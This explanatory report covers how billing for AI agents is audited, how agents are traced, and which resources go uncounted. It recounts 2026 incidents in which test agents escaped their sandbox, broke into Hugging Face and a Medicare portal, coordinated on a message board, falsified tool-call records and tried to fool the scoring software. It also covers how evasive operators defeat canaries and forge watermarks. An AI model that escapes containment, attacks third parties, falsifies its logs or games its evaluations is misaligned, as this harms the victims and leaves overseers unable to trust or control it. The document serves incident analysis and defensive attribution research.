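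In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed that a provider could pass both audits with inflated counts. In the most permissive case, they raised the count by 1,469% on average, which would turn an accurate $100 bill into a $1,569 one. A third audit, designed for services that show their reasoning, still let through an increase of about 51%, partly because the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way. All three audits test whether a count is plausible, using evidence that the provider supplies or can influence. The study covers only these three methods. It assumes a provider that wants to cheat and offers no evidence that any real provider does.

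One remedy is to count tokens inside trusted hardware, a sealed part of a processor that signs its results so that outsiders can check which program produced them. Hoque and colleagues say this would be enough to verify the count for visible text. For hidden reasoning, a dishonest provider could still feed in padding that the model never generated, and the hardware would count it. To prevent that, the hardware would have to certify the model's whole computation, or the provider would have to supply a mathematical proof of it. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes an audit based on such proofs and describes the overhead as negligible compared with serving billions of requests a day. No audit of this kind would show whether the reasoning was necessary, because a model that reasons at length about an easy question does use the tokens.

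An inflated count would use up the budget sooner, so the agents would get less work done for the money, but they would stay within the firm's cap. A count that is too low is worse, because if the provider's reply leaves out tokens it will later bill for, the firm's program returns too much to the budget at settlement and the agents overspend. This can happen without dishonesty, and Khan cites several fault reports in which usage figures were missing from providers' replies.

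Billing gets harder to check when a broker stands between the firm and several model providers. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Did My Tokens Go?* that a broker could bill one genuine receipt twice and leave out another. Each receipt would pass inspection, and the total would match the receipts listed. In their system, TokenProv, the user first signs an authorisation that limits spending, tokens, attempts and retries. The companies on either side of each handover then sign a record of it, and an auditor checks that every call a provider accepted matches exactly one receipt.

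In tests with five models, the system added 54 to 66 milliseconds to each request, and the auditor rejected all 1,600 attempted frauds. Its guarantees cover only calls for which someone provides a signed record, and they rely on the call numbers that the firm's own harness assigns. If the harness recorded one of search-1's calls under payment-2's name, the receipt could still be valid, but the firm would charge the wrong agent.

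## How well could the agent incidents of 2026 be traced?

The firm in the venue example knows from the start that its own agents paid the deposits, but the victims of the real incidents of 2026 knew less. In June, an Australian government agency did not notice an intruder at all. In July, Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems but could not tell whose agent it was. The Hugging Face case is better documented because the victim, the company responsible and a team of outside reviewers have all published accounts.

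### From break-in to attribution

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It intended to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. Some of them got out, and went looking in Hugging Face's systems for material that would help them pass. A technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these dates:

- **8 July:** Agents reach the public internet.
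- **11 to 13 July:** Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, the ones that serve its customers.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the intrusion.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder has affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** At 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems.
- **20 July:** OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face.
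- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses this publicly.

Accounts differ on the date of the first contact. Willison (2026) gives 16 July in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, summarizing a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. The technical report states that the contact came the day after the disclosure, which would be 17 July. This is the better date because the report is OpenAI's later, written account of its own action.

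Nine days passed between the break-in and its attribution. Hugging Face took about two days to find the intruder and lock it out, and three more to report the break-in publicly. OpenAI recognised the agents as its own four days later.

Luck played a large part in connecting the two investigations. The alert on 19 July concerned agents that were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which according to OpenAI played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might not have looked. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account at a third company. They contacted Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same third-party account and the network name of an OpenAI server. The credentials,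 the account and the server name linked the investigations, and none of them was an agent identifier.

OpenAI had earlier warnings, too. On 27 June, an alert led its responders to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using an internal software-package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic brought the service down, and the next day responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed its security tests on 7 July. The company had therefore traced suspicious activity to the right test on 27 June, but nobody thought it was serious enough to stop the test.

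### What each set of records contributed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected the intrusion with software that uses language models to sort security alerts. The company then had AI agents analyze the intruder's action log, which contained more than 17,000 events. This took hours, where the company says it would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the attack commands in the log, so it used GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own computers.

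This analysis showed which credentials the intruder had touched and how it had moved through the systems, but not which model the intruder used. Hugging Face could not say whether the model ran on a provider's service or on the attacker's own machines. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, OpenAI supplied the information that Hugging Face couldn't.

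Hugging Face published a fuller timeline on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Much of the evidence came from outside the company. The agents had taken over a computing environment belonging to another firm's customer and used it as a base. While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from there and matched them with its own.

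According to the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, about 4,900 of the 17,600 actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents got into the production systems. Hugging Face's own servers probably recorded few of these. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 failed, so the total is a poor measure of how much damage the agents did.

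The summary refers throughout to "the agent", as if there had been only one. OpenAI could tell the agents apart because it had stored a transcript of each one's actions and reasoning. Its records also showed that two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that did most of the work.

OpenAI then let in two outside reviewers from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

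The reviewers had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts. They identified who wrote each message by finding the transcript step that posted it, and they also found the steps in which other agents read it. To check for missing agents, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the step that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, although they could see only a little over 90% of it because of gaps in the transcripts.

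Several things made the work harder than this suggests:

- **Times:** The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the reviewers had to estimate them.
- **Names:** The agents chose their own names, and the board did not check them. Wijk and colleagues first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent.
- **Impersonation:** On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name. Some agents then began to sign messages with keys they had made themselves. At least 19 published a public key, and they sent 429 signed messages. A signature showed that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but nothing tied the key to a particular agent in OpenAI's records.
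- **False entries:** In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had made the record of a tool call differ from what really ran. The reviewers saw only small, obvious tests of this, but could not rule out subtler cases.
- **The reader:** Nobody could read so much text in six days, so the reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, spending about $400,000 worth of API credits. It made errors that they did not catch for some time. It was also one of the two models under investigation, and they could not exclude the possibility that it had misled them.

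The false entries are the most troubling of these for anyone who relies on activity logs. A hash chain would not have exposed them, because the entries were already false when the software stored them. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its monitors. This claim is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts that OpenAI gave the reviewers, unless the monitors use a different copy.

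The records also led to different conclusions about motive. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI describes the attack in similar terms. Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' messages and reasoning, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked so they could fool it. Many of the agents already believed their tasks were impossible, so searching for legitimate solutions would have made little sense.

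### What a count per agent would have missed

OpenAI had given each agent its own task and its own budget. On the message board, the agents pooled both.

The agent that started the board, PHASEONE10841, was stuck on an impossible task. About ten hours later, a new agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget introduced itself. The reviewers call it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI withheld part of its name. PHASEONE10841 sent the new agent its research notes. Counting resource use per agent would attribute the research to PHASEONE10841 and show PHASEONE[big] making quick progress with few resources.

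PHASEONE[big] then began assigning work to other agents. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the reviewers sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with it, directly or through other agents. The tokens these agents used for that work would appear in their own accounts.

Some agents went further and sacrificed their own tasks. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably make them fail but would give the others useful information. A per-agent count would not distinguish these recruits from other agents that ran out of budget and failed.

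Agents also shared what they found during the attack itself. An agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and posted them for the others to use. OpenAI also describes an agent that read results other agents had taken from Hugging Face and placed in a public dataset. That agent never accessed the production systems, so a count of each agent's calls to them would show zero for it.

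Limits on each agent don't cap the total resources a group like this can use. If 700 agents each had a hypothetical budget of $100, they could spend $70,000 on a common project without any of them exceeding its limit. The conservation rule in *Agent Contracts* would not prevent this, because these agents were not sub-agents sharing one parent's budget. An ordinary trace would show them as separate tasks with no links between them. The agents were linked by their messages, and a trace would show those links only if it recorded which messages each agent had read before it acted.

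It is also hard to say which agents were decisive. Other agents soon reproduced 38148c's first way into Hugging Face, so another agent might have found it if 38148c had never run. Reid and colleagues warn that some harm can only be attributed to a group. That is partly true here, but the 700 agents did not contribute equally, so a fair account would have to name a few individual agents as well as the group. An agent called JAN183411, for example, was the first to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and then helped to coordinate the others.

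### The Medicare portal and two other disclosures

The search in the Medicare case began with the agent, whereas in the Hugging Face case it began with a victim and led to the agents. On 18 June (19 June in Australian time, the date some accounts give), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. It got into non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patient records.

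Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, did not notice the break-in. OpenAI found it during a review of its agents' past behaviour begun after the Hugging Face incident, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* covers government documents released in November, which show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

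The email came 84 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay after it knew to "validating and investigating the facts". The email went to an address for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email.

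Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed the victims much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered without the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

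Much less is public about similar incidents at Anthropic and Google. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, in incidents dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Google confirmed its case in September. The Ukrainian news item *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (bzh.life) briefly reports that Google's Gemini model gained access to three companies' systems during a security test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's incidents seem to have begun earlier.

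All the dates in this table are from 2026, and a blank cell means that no date is public.

| Case | Event | Detection | Attribution | Notification of the victim | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July (Hugging Face); 19 July (OpenAI's internal alert) | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August (OpenAI) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
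| Anthropic's tests | From April | | | | 30 July |
| Google's test | May | | | | September |

Detection and attribution have the same date in the Medicare case because OpenAI found the break-in in its own agents' records. Disclosure dates can't fill the gaps in the last two rows, because disclosure can come before or after attribution. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion four days before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, while the Medicare breach became public at least six weeks after OpenAI had traced it.

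### Would an identifier, a better log or a budget have helped?

Nobody has tested this, so any answer is an inference from the published accounts.

In the Hugging Face case, an identifier would probably have helped only if OpenAI's network had attached it automatically, since the agents had no reason to label themselves. Even then, the identifier might not have stayed attached to their requests. Wijk and colleagues found that on 10 July, Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. But the main attack came through the other firm's computing environment, where the agents were also using borrowed credentials. An outsider would then need a way to trace agents that carry no identifier, such as the proposed canary protocol.

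Sharing clues might have saved more time than a new identifier would have. Hugging Face's post of 16 July did not name any servers or accounts. If its investigators had already found the OpenAI server's name, and had mentioned it when OpenAI got in touch the next day, the two companies could have made the connection three days sooner. The date they found the name has not been publicly reported.

OpenAI had detailed logs, but nobody seems to have been checking them for contact with outside companies. A simple daily list of the outside services that test agents had reached would probably have included Hugging Face by 11 July. OpenAI says its current software for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It made this estimate in hindsight, and the outside reviewers did not check it.

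A smaller budget for each agent would probably have reduced the number that joined in, because OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to use the board, but it would not have made them easier to identify. A limit on their combined traffic looks more promising. The agents had already been exposed once, when their traffic brought down the package service on 4 July, and an alarm set below that level might have gone off again before 11 July.

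In the Medicare incident, an identifier could have helped if someone had been reading the portal's logs. The portal refused some of the agent's requests before the agent got in, so if those requests had been signed, the logs would have shown OpenAI's name next to the refusals in June. But the agency noticed nothing unusual, and it would not have noticed a name in logs that nobody read.

Better logging at OpenAI would have made little difference, since the company found the incident in records it already had. The delay came from not searching them sooner. Searching afterwards is also expensive. OpenAI said its wider review covered about 50 petabytes of data, used around 7,000 processors and cost more than $500,000 a day. It has informed over 100 organisations of incidents. Monitoring the agent as it worked might have eliminated most of the 55 days that passed before OpenAI recorded the break-in.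 The next 29 days depended on when OpenAI chose to tell the victim, so no identifier or log would have shortened them. A resource budget would probably not have helped either, as nothing in the public accounts suggests that the agent used an unusual amount of any resource.

Even this kind of inference isn't possible in the Anthropic and Google cases. Without dates for detection and attribution, outsiders can't tell whether the time was spent noticing the break-ins, tracing them or deciding to announce them.

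## Can an outsider trace an agent that carries no identifier?

Suppose an agent sends a venue forty booking enquiries a day, and nothing in them shows whose agent it is. The venue's manager has the messages, and some model provider has the agent's account. But if the manager can report only that an agent was bothering the venue at ten past two, no provider could find the right session (the provider's record of one conversation with the model).

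In *Who Owns This Agent?* (May 2026, since revised), Chocron and colleagues call the task of linking an agent to its owner the agent attribution problem. They propose placing a distinctive signal, called a canary, in text that the agent will read. If the agent passes that text to its model, the canary ends up in the model provider's logs, where the provider can search for it.

### The canary protocol, step by step

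For the unwanted enquiries, the protocol would work like this:

1. The manager reports the agent to an investigator who has the authority to request a search (who that should be is a legal question). The investigator draws up a list of possible signals, picks a few at random and keeps her choice secret.
2. She works the chosen signals into a reply to the agent's next enquiry and notes when the agent receives it.
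3. She sends the signals and the time to every participating model provider.
4. Each provider searches only the sessions that were active around that time, allowing for delays and for clocks that disagree. It counts the signals in each session's input and lists the sessions that reach an agreed minimum, best matches first.
5. Staff at the provider review the list. They can warn, slow down or suspend an account, or pass its details to the investigator.

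Operators don't have to register their agents or attach anything to their requests, so the protocol can trace agents whose operators never agreed to identify them. The provider does the searching, so the investigator doesn't see unrelated customers' sessions. The amount of searching depends on how many sessions were active at the time, not on the size of the whole archive.

Some agents never accept messages from outside, so the investigator has to predict where the agent will go next, put the signals there, and set an alert that goes off when something reads them. This is feasible if the agent keeps returning to one website or is working through a company's staff list in order. If she guesses wrong, the search finds nothing, but the mistake doesn't incriminate anyone else.

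### Exact text, meaning and the m-of-k rule

The simplest canary is a piece of exact text, such as a random reference number. One is enough, because a long random string almost never appears in another session. In tests by Chocron and colleagues, a plain text search found every reference number they had put into a conversation. The investigator may not need to plant a canary, because any passage that is unique among the active sessions will work. If the agent had already seen a booking reference on venue B's website, the provider could search for that.

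The text has to reach the model unchanged, but ordinary software often changes it. A voice agent may mishear a reference number, and a browsing agent may summarise a page before its main model reads it. Chocron and colleagues ran marked web pages through several common extraction tools. They show results for the best eight of 30 kinds of mark. Simple tools kept nearly all of these. Fewer survived when a language model did the extracting, though the survival rate was still above 60% for each kind.

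A meaning-based canary is a property of the text that should survive a change of wording. For example, the reply to the agent might sound impatient, or a web page might read like a charity's. The provider checks for the property with a classifier, a program trained to judge whether a text has a given property, because there is no exact string to search for. One property isn't enough to identify the agent's session, since thousands of other sessions will also contain an impatient message. The investigator therefore combines $k$ properties and counts a session as a match if the classifier finds at least $m$ of them.

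An invented example shows why $m$ is usually smaller than $k$. Suppose the classifier finds each of five properties 90% of the time in the marked session, and 10% of the time in any other session. If the properties are independent, and $q$ is the chance of finding one of them, the chance of finding at least $m$ is:

$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ of } k) = \sum_{i=m}^{k} \binom{k}{i}\, q^i (1-q)^{k-i}$$

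| Properties required, out of 5 | Chance of finding the marked session | Chance that another session matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 41% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.046% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 0.001% |

Requiring a session to show all five properties would miss two in five marked sessions, while requiring only one property would match almost half of other people's sessions. Chocron and colleagues measured the rates instead of calculating them because real properties aren't independent. For example, an impatient writer is probably also more likely to sound angry.

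The anonymous follow-up *Canary-Based Attribution of AI Agents under Paraphrasing Attacks* tested the rule on 200 synthetic chats, using keyword lists as the classifier. After a program reworded the text, the rule found 47.5% of the marked chats when it required both of two properties, 78.5% when it required two of three, and 32.0% when it required all three. The formula gives nearly the same results (77% and 33% for the last two) if each property survives rewording about 69% of the time. Adding a third property while still requiring only two therefore helped a great deal, at least with a crude classifier and one kind of chat.

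### Three sets of tests

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol on three kinds of material:

- **Conversations:** A small language model, Qwen 2.5-7B, wrote 200,000 conversations of twelve messages each. The signals came from a list of 30 writing patterns. About 180,000 unmarked conversations served to measure false matches.
- **Web pages:** The researchers marked pages from a sample of 10,000 real English ones, using a list of 28 types of content and layout. They measured false matches on about 200,000 unmarked pages.
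- **Hacking exercises:** An agent tried to break into purpose-built web applications in fifteen exercises, whose pages carried signals from the same list of 28. There were 300 unmarked sessions, but the researchers used half of them to adjust the classifier, which left 150 to measure false matches.

The table below shows the results with five signals. The last two columns give the recovery rates when the operator was trying to evade the search.

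| Setting | Signals required | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions that matched | Found, if the evasive operator did not know the list of signals | Found, if it knew the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

The 19.2% is the most worrying figure, because scams and harassment happen in conversation and the people behind them have a reason to hide. More signals help somewhat. When the provider used nine signals and had to find four of them, it recovered 47% of conversations from an evasive operator that knew the list of signals.

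Stricter rules reduce false matches but miss more of the marked sessions. Requiring all five signals on web pages cut false matches from 10.6% to 2.0%, and the share of marked pages found fell from 96.9% to 86.3%. These are the strictest results that Chocron and colleagues report in detail:

| Setting | Signals required | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% |
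| Web pages | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% |
| Hacking exercises | 7 of 7 | 96.9% | 1.80% |

Results may be worse in practice, because the same small model wrote the conversations and inserted the signals, and real people write in more varied ways. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones. A longer text gives the classifier more chances to find any property, so some of the apparent success may be due to length. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the marked texts with unmarked texts of the same length, which would settle this. If length does matter, long innocent sessions would also match more often than the table suggests.

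The hacking figures are the least certain. The 96.4% in the first table represents 27 of 28 marked sessions. With only 150 unmarked sessions, each false match changes the false-match rate by about 0.7 percentage points. The researchers also disclose that they chose the classifier's sensitivity after seeing how each setting performed on those 150 sessions. None of the tests used a model provider's real logs.

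### From a false match rate to a list of suspects

A false match rate of 0.20% sounds low, but the provider applies it to everyone who happened to be using the model at the time. Suppose 50,000 sessions were active. With the strictest rule for conversations, the expected number of innocent sessions on the list is:

$$50{,}000 \times 0.002 = 100$$

The session the investigator wants is on the list 79% of the time. When it is, a session picked at random from the roughly 101 listed has about a 1% chance of being the right one. Ranking sessions by how many of the signals they contain should improve those odds if the true session tends to contain more. A list of 101 is still far easier to review than 50,000 sessions. Chocron and colleagues present it as a starting point for review, and it would be poor grounds for suspending anyone. At the 10.6% false match rate for web pages in the first table,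 the list would contain 5,300 innocent sessions.

The investigator could repeat the procedure with a new set of signals and keep only the sessions that match both times. If the two rounds are independent, she can multiply the rates:

$$50{,}000 \times 0.002^2 = 0.2 \qquad\qquad 0.79^2 \approx 0.62$$

She would then expect 0.2 innocent sessions on her list, and would find the right one about 62% of the time, down from 79%. Across many such investigations, roughly three-quarters of the sessions left on the lists would be the right ones.

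The rounds may well not be independent. An innocent session can match because it is long and contains many of the properties on the investigator's list, and such a session is likely to match the next selection too. If only ten of the 100 false matches were like this, about ten innocent sessions would remain after the second round instead of 0.2. Misses can also repeat, because an agent that strips the signals out of one message will probably do the same to the next. The second round would then lose fewer true sessions than the calculation suggests, but only because the first round had already missed the agents that strip out signals.

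Tracing is also harder if the agent starts a new session between rounds. The investigator can then only look for accounts that match in both rounds, and a large customer can easily do so by chance. At a false-match rate of 0.20% per session, a company with 1,000 active sessions has an 86% chance of at least one false match in each round. It would probably match in both even if it had nothing to do with venue B.

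Small tests can't show that a false match rate is low enough for this purpose. The follow-up found no false matches among 200 unmarked chats when a match required two signals. But if the true rate were 0.5%, there would still be more than a one-in-three chance of finding none in 200 chats, and a search of 50,000 innocent sessions would produce about 250 false matches. An exact-text canary avoids most of this problem, so an investigator would probably try one first and use meaning-based canaries only if that search found nothing.

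### Why a watermark usually doesn't lead to an account

Watermarking seems to offer a simpler solution, because the agent's own messages could carry the mark. In the best-known design, the provider's software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the model's vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before each new token. It then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green one. Anyone with the key can count the green tokens in a text and calculate how unusual the total is:

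$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $G$ is the number of green ones, and $\gamma$ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. If half the vocabulary is green, an ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. A text with 130 scores 4.2, which would happen by chance in fewer than one ordinary text in 10,000. The manager of venue B would then know that the enquiries came from a particular provider's model, but the text of every customer of that provider would carry the same mark.

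A watermark could show which customer's account produced a text if the provider gave each customer a different mark. Chocron and colleagues' conclusion that watermarks can at best show which model wrote a text is therefore true only of ordinary watermarks. In *WeaveMark*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) hid a 32-bit number in 200 tokens of text, which is enough to distinguish about 4.3 billion accounts, and recovered the whole number 89.8% of the time. Getting every bit right is difficult but necessary, because a number with one wrong bit would point to a different account. An earlier method, BiMark, recovered 93.2% of the individual bits in the same test but the complete number only 20.8% of the time.

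This also makes some published figures hard to compare. *HiMark* (2026) reports 90.01% accuracy in extracting 32 bits from 300 tokens after rewording. If that figure counts individual bits, all 32 would be recovered correctly far less often.

A watermark with an account number would suit the forty enquiries because they are written messages. It would have been little use for the deposits in the original venue case, because a name, a date and a card number leave the model almost no choice of words. The provider has to add the watermark when the model writes the text, so the method can't trace messages from providers that haven't adopted it. Anyone who can read the account numbers could also identify the customers behind ordinary messages. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) therefore recommends encrypting or anonymising the numbers, and advises against relying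 on a watermark alone when the stakes are high.

Other researchers hide the mark in what an agent does. *AgentMark* (2026) encodes an identifier in the agent's choices between possible next steps, so the mark can survive even if a website records only the actions. But the mark can also be fragile. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) note in *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* that in AgentMark's own test, recovery of the hidden bits fell to 16.8% when the agent's observations were reworded.

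Forgery is a more serious problem because it can incriminate an innocent company. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Rahaman, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone who had seen 200 logs from a marked agent could make other agents' logs appear to carry the same mark. Of 50 attempts against each of three designs, 9 to 41 passed a check for the claimed owner's mark, and the checker attributed 4 to 21 to that owner. With the paper's own design, which changes the pattern in every session, one forgery passed the check and none was falsely attributed.

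That design can distinguish only 256 owners. Anyone checking the mark needs the secret key and a log of the agent's actions that includes the probability of each possible choice. Venue B has neither. Such marks could help an operator prove that a disputed log came from its agent, but they don't help a stranger who has only the agent's messages.

### Fingerprints of models and harnesses

Fingerprinting works on unmarked agents because it relies on differences in how models and harnesses behave. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services for agents that break into computers. A decoy appears to hold valuable passwords but releases them only after the agent has named its model and written several short documents. The researchers use the stated name if it looks genuine and otherwise compare the writing with samples from known models. In tests of 15 models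 on two decoys, this method identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs.

Another decoy identifies the harness from technical behavior, such as how long the harness waits for a slow reply. It identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs. When the researchers told agents to give a false model name, the stated name was correct in 8% of runs, down from 95%. Writing style still identified the model in 77% of runs, compared with 81% before. However, these runs used six models and one type of task. Across the full set of 15 models, writing style alone identified the model only about half the time.

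Even a correct fingerprint identifies only a product, which thousands of customers may use. It may be most useful together with a canary, since the investigator could use the fingerprint to decide which provider to ask first. Hugging Face lacked that information in July, but a fingerprint might not have supplied it, because an unreleased model carried out most of that attack and would not have been among anyone's samples.

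Investigators can also get this information by luck. According to Pasquini and colleagues, the security company Palo Alto Networks identified the model and harness used in one campaign because the attacker had left session logs and configuration files exposed.

Some related methods group evidence without naming anyone. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect attacks on different agents in one organisation that came from the same source. The method compares the wording of the prompts and the sequence of tools used, as recorded by a shared gateway. Given one pair of sessions from the same campaign and one unrelated pair, it scores the related pair higher 82% of the time. This could show venue B that two apparently separate nuisances had the same source, which would give an investigator more messages to work with. *When Only the Final Text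 Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) covers how to decide which agent in a team was responsible when the logs and identifiers are gone. That would help a firm examine its own agents, but it wouldn't tell an outsider which firm to approach.

### Agents that the protocol can't reach

The canary protocol requires a model provider to search its logs, so it can't identify customers of a provider that keeps no logs or refuses to take part. It also can't identify people who run a model themselves, a case Chocron and colleagues leave out of scope.

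Even a provider that keeps ordinary logs might not have the data the search needs. In the conversation tests, the classifier's input was the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing text, rather than the text itself. A provider would have to keep the activations for every active session until the request arrived, or use a classifier that works from the stored text.

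An investigator can't send a message with new signals to an agent that has stopped running. The payment sub-agent in the venue case ran for a few minutes, and nobody noticed the double booking for two days. By then, an investigator could only ask the provider to search for some unique text that the agent had already read, if the provider still had the log.

A correct match can also lead to the wrong person. The match shows that a session received the marked text, which is strong evidence if the investigator sent that text privately to one agent. If she put it on a public web page, a customer's research assistant might have read it for an innocent reason. The account may also belong to a company that resells access to the model, or to someone whose API key a thief is using. The provider's records would then point to a customer who had never heard of venue B, and the investigator would have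 to continue from that customer's own logs.

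## What goes uncounted when an agent acts through untracked software?

Suppose the employee had also asked the booking agent to watch for cheaper dates. Search-1 writes a short script that collects the venues' prices at 2 a.m. every day and sends them to a language model for a summary. It adds the script to the machine's scheduled jobs, reports that it has finished, and ends. The script keeps running for weeks at the firm's expense, long after the log's last entry for search-1.

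An agent's direct use is whatever providers charge to an account, key or budget that the operator has assigned to it. Its induced use is what other people or systems spend because of something it said or made. Search-1's direct use stopped when its task ended, and the nightly summaries are induced use. Agents can cause induced use through several kinds of software, and whether the firm can see it depends mostly on whose account is charged.

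### Code that outlives its agent

The nightly script does leave records. The model provider has a record of a series of calls on the firm's key just after two. The machine's job list includes the script's name, and the harness's log may show that search-1 saved a file. But nothing on the bill links the calls to the script. The job list doesn't link the script to search-1 either, because it normally identifies a job's owner only by system account, and all three agents share one.

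An agent's trace can miss work done through untracked software even while the agent is running. According to *Agent-Warden* (2026), which presents a tracing system for the operating system kernel, one high-level instruction can set off a series of low-level operations that the agent's own trace leaves out. The trace is likely to miss activity such as scripts that the agent writes and programs that it starts in the background.

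Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, worry that such leftovers will multiply. They study "shadow IT", the software that people use at work without their IT department's approval, and they count the scripts, automations and tool connections that agents leave behind as a new layer of it. Some leftovers call a model themselves and could create more. Their model of the growth is:

$$X_{t+1} = (1 - \delta + \sigma\phi)\,X_t + \rho A_t$$

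Here $X_t$ is the number of leftover items in month $t$, and $\delta$ is the share that disappears each month because somebody removes or abandons it. $A_t$ is the number of employees using unapproved agents, each of whom adds $\rho$ items a month. A share $\phi$ of the items can act by themselves, and each of these creates $\sigma$ new items a month.

The total levels off if $\sigma\phi$ is smaller than $\delta$ and grows exponentially if it is larger. In one of the paper's illustrations, existing items generate new ones at a rate of 10% a month. If the organisation removes 5% of items a month, the total eventually grows by about 5% a month and doubles roughly every 14 months. If it removes 15%, the total levels off at ten items per employee.

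Canale and Soulis chose these values to show the possible patterns, and they know of no measurement of $\sigma$. Search-1's script would add nothing to $\sigma$, because it only writes summaries. The exponential growth follows from the form of the equation, which sets no limit on money or useful things to automate. The model does show why removing scripts matters, and nobody can deliberately remove a script without first finding it.

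### Work on somebody else's account

Now suppose the booking agent passes part of the search to a research agent at a second AI company, through the employee's personal account. The second company records the whole session under her name and charges her own card. The firm's trace contains only the request and the reply. Chan and colleagues mention that an agent might also train or program a new agent, in which case there may be no request to a second company.

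A shared API key can make an agent's recorded spending too high or too low. If a developer tests her own program with the booking agents' key, the charges to that key include calls that no agent made. If the booking agent uses the marketing department's key, marketing is billed and the booking budget shows no charge. The model provider sees the key, the time and the network address, but the address can't distinguish two programs running on one machine. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe API keys as static credentials that often give broad and persistent access, so the problem can last for years.

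Some tool providers pay for the computing their tools use. A venue comparison service might run a language model for every query search-1 sends and pay the model provider itself. The firm's records would show only a monthly subscription, or nothing if the service is free.

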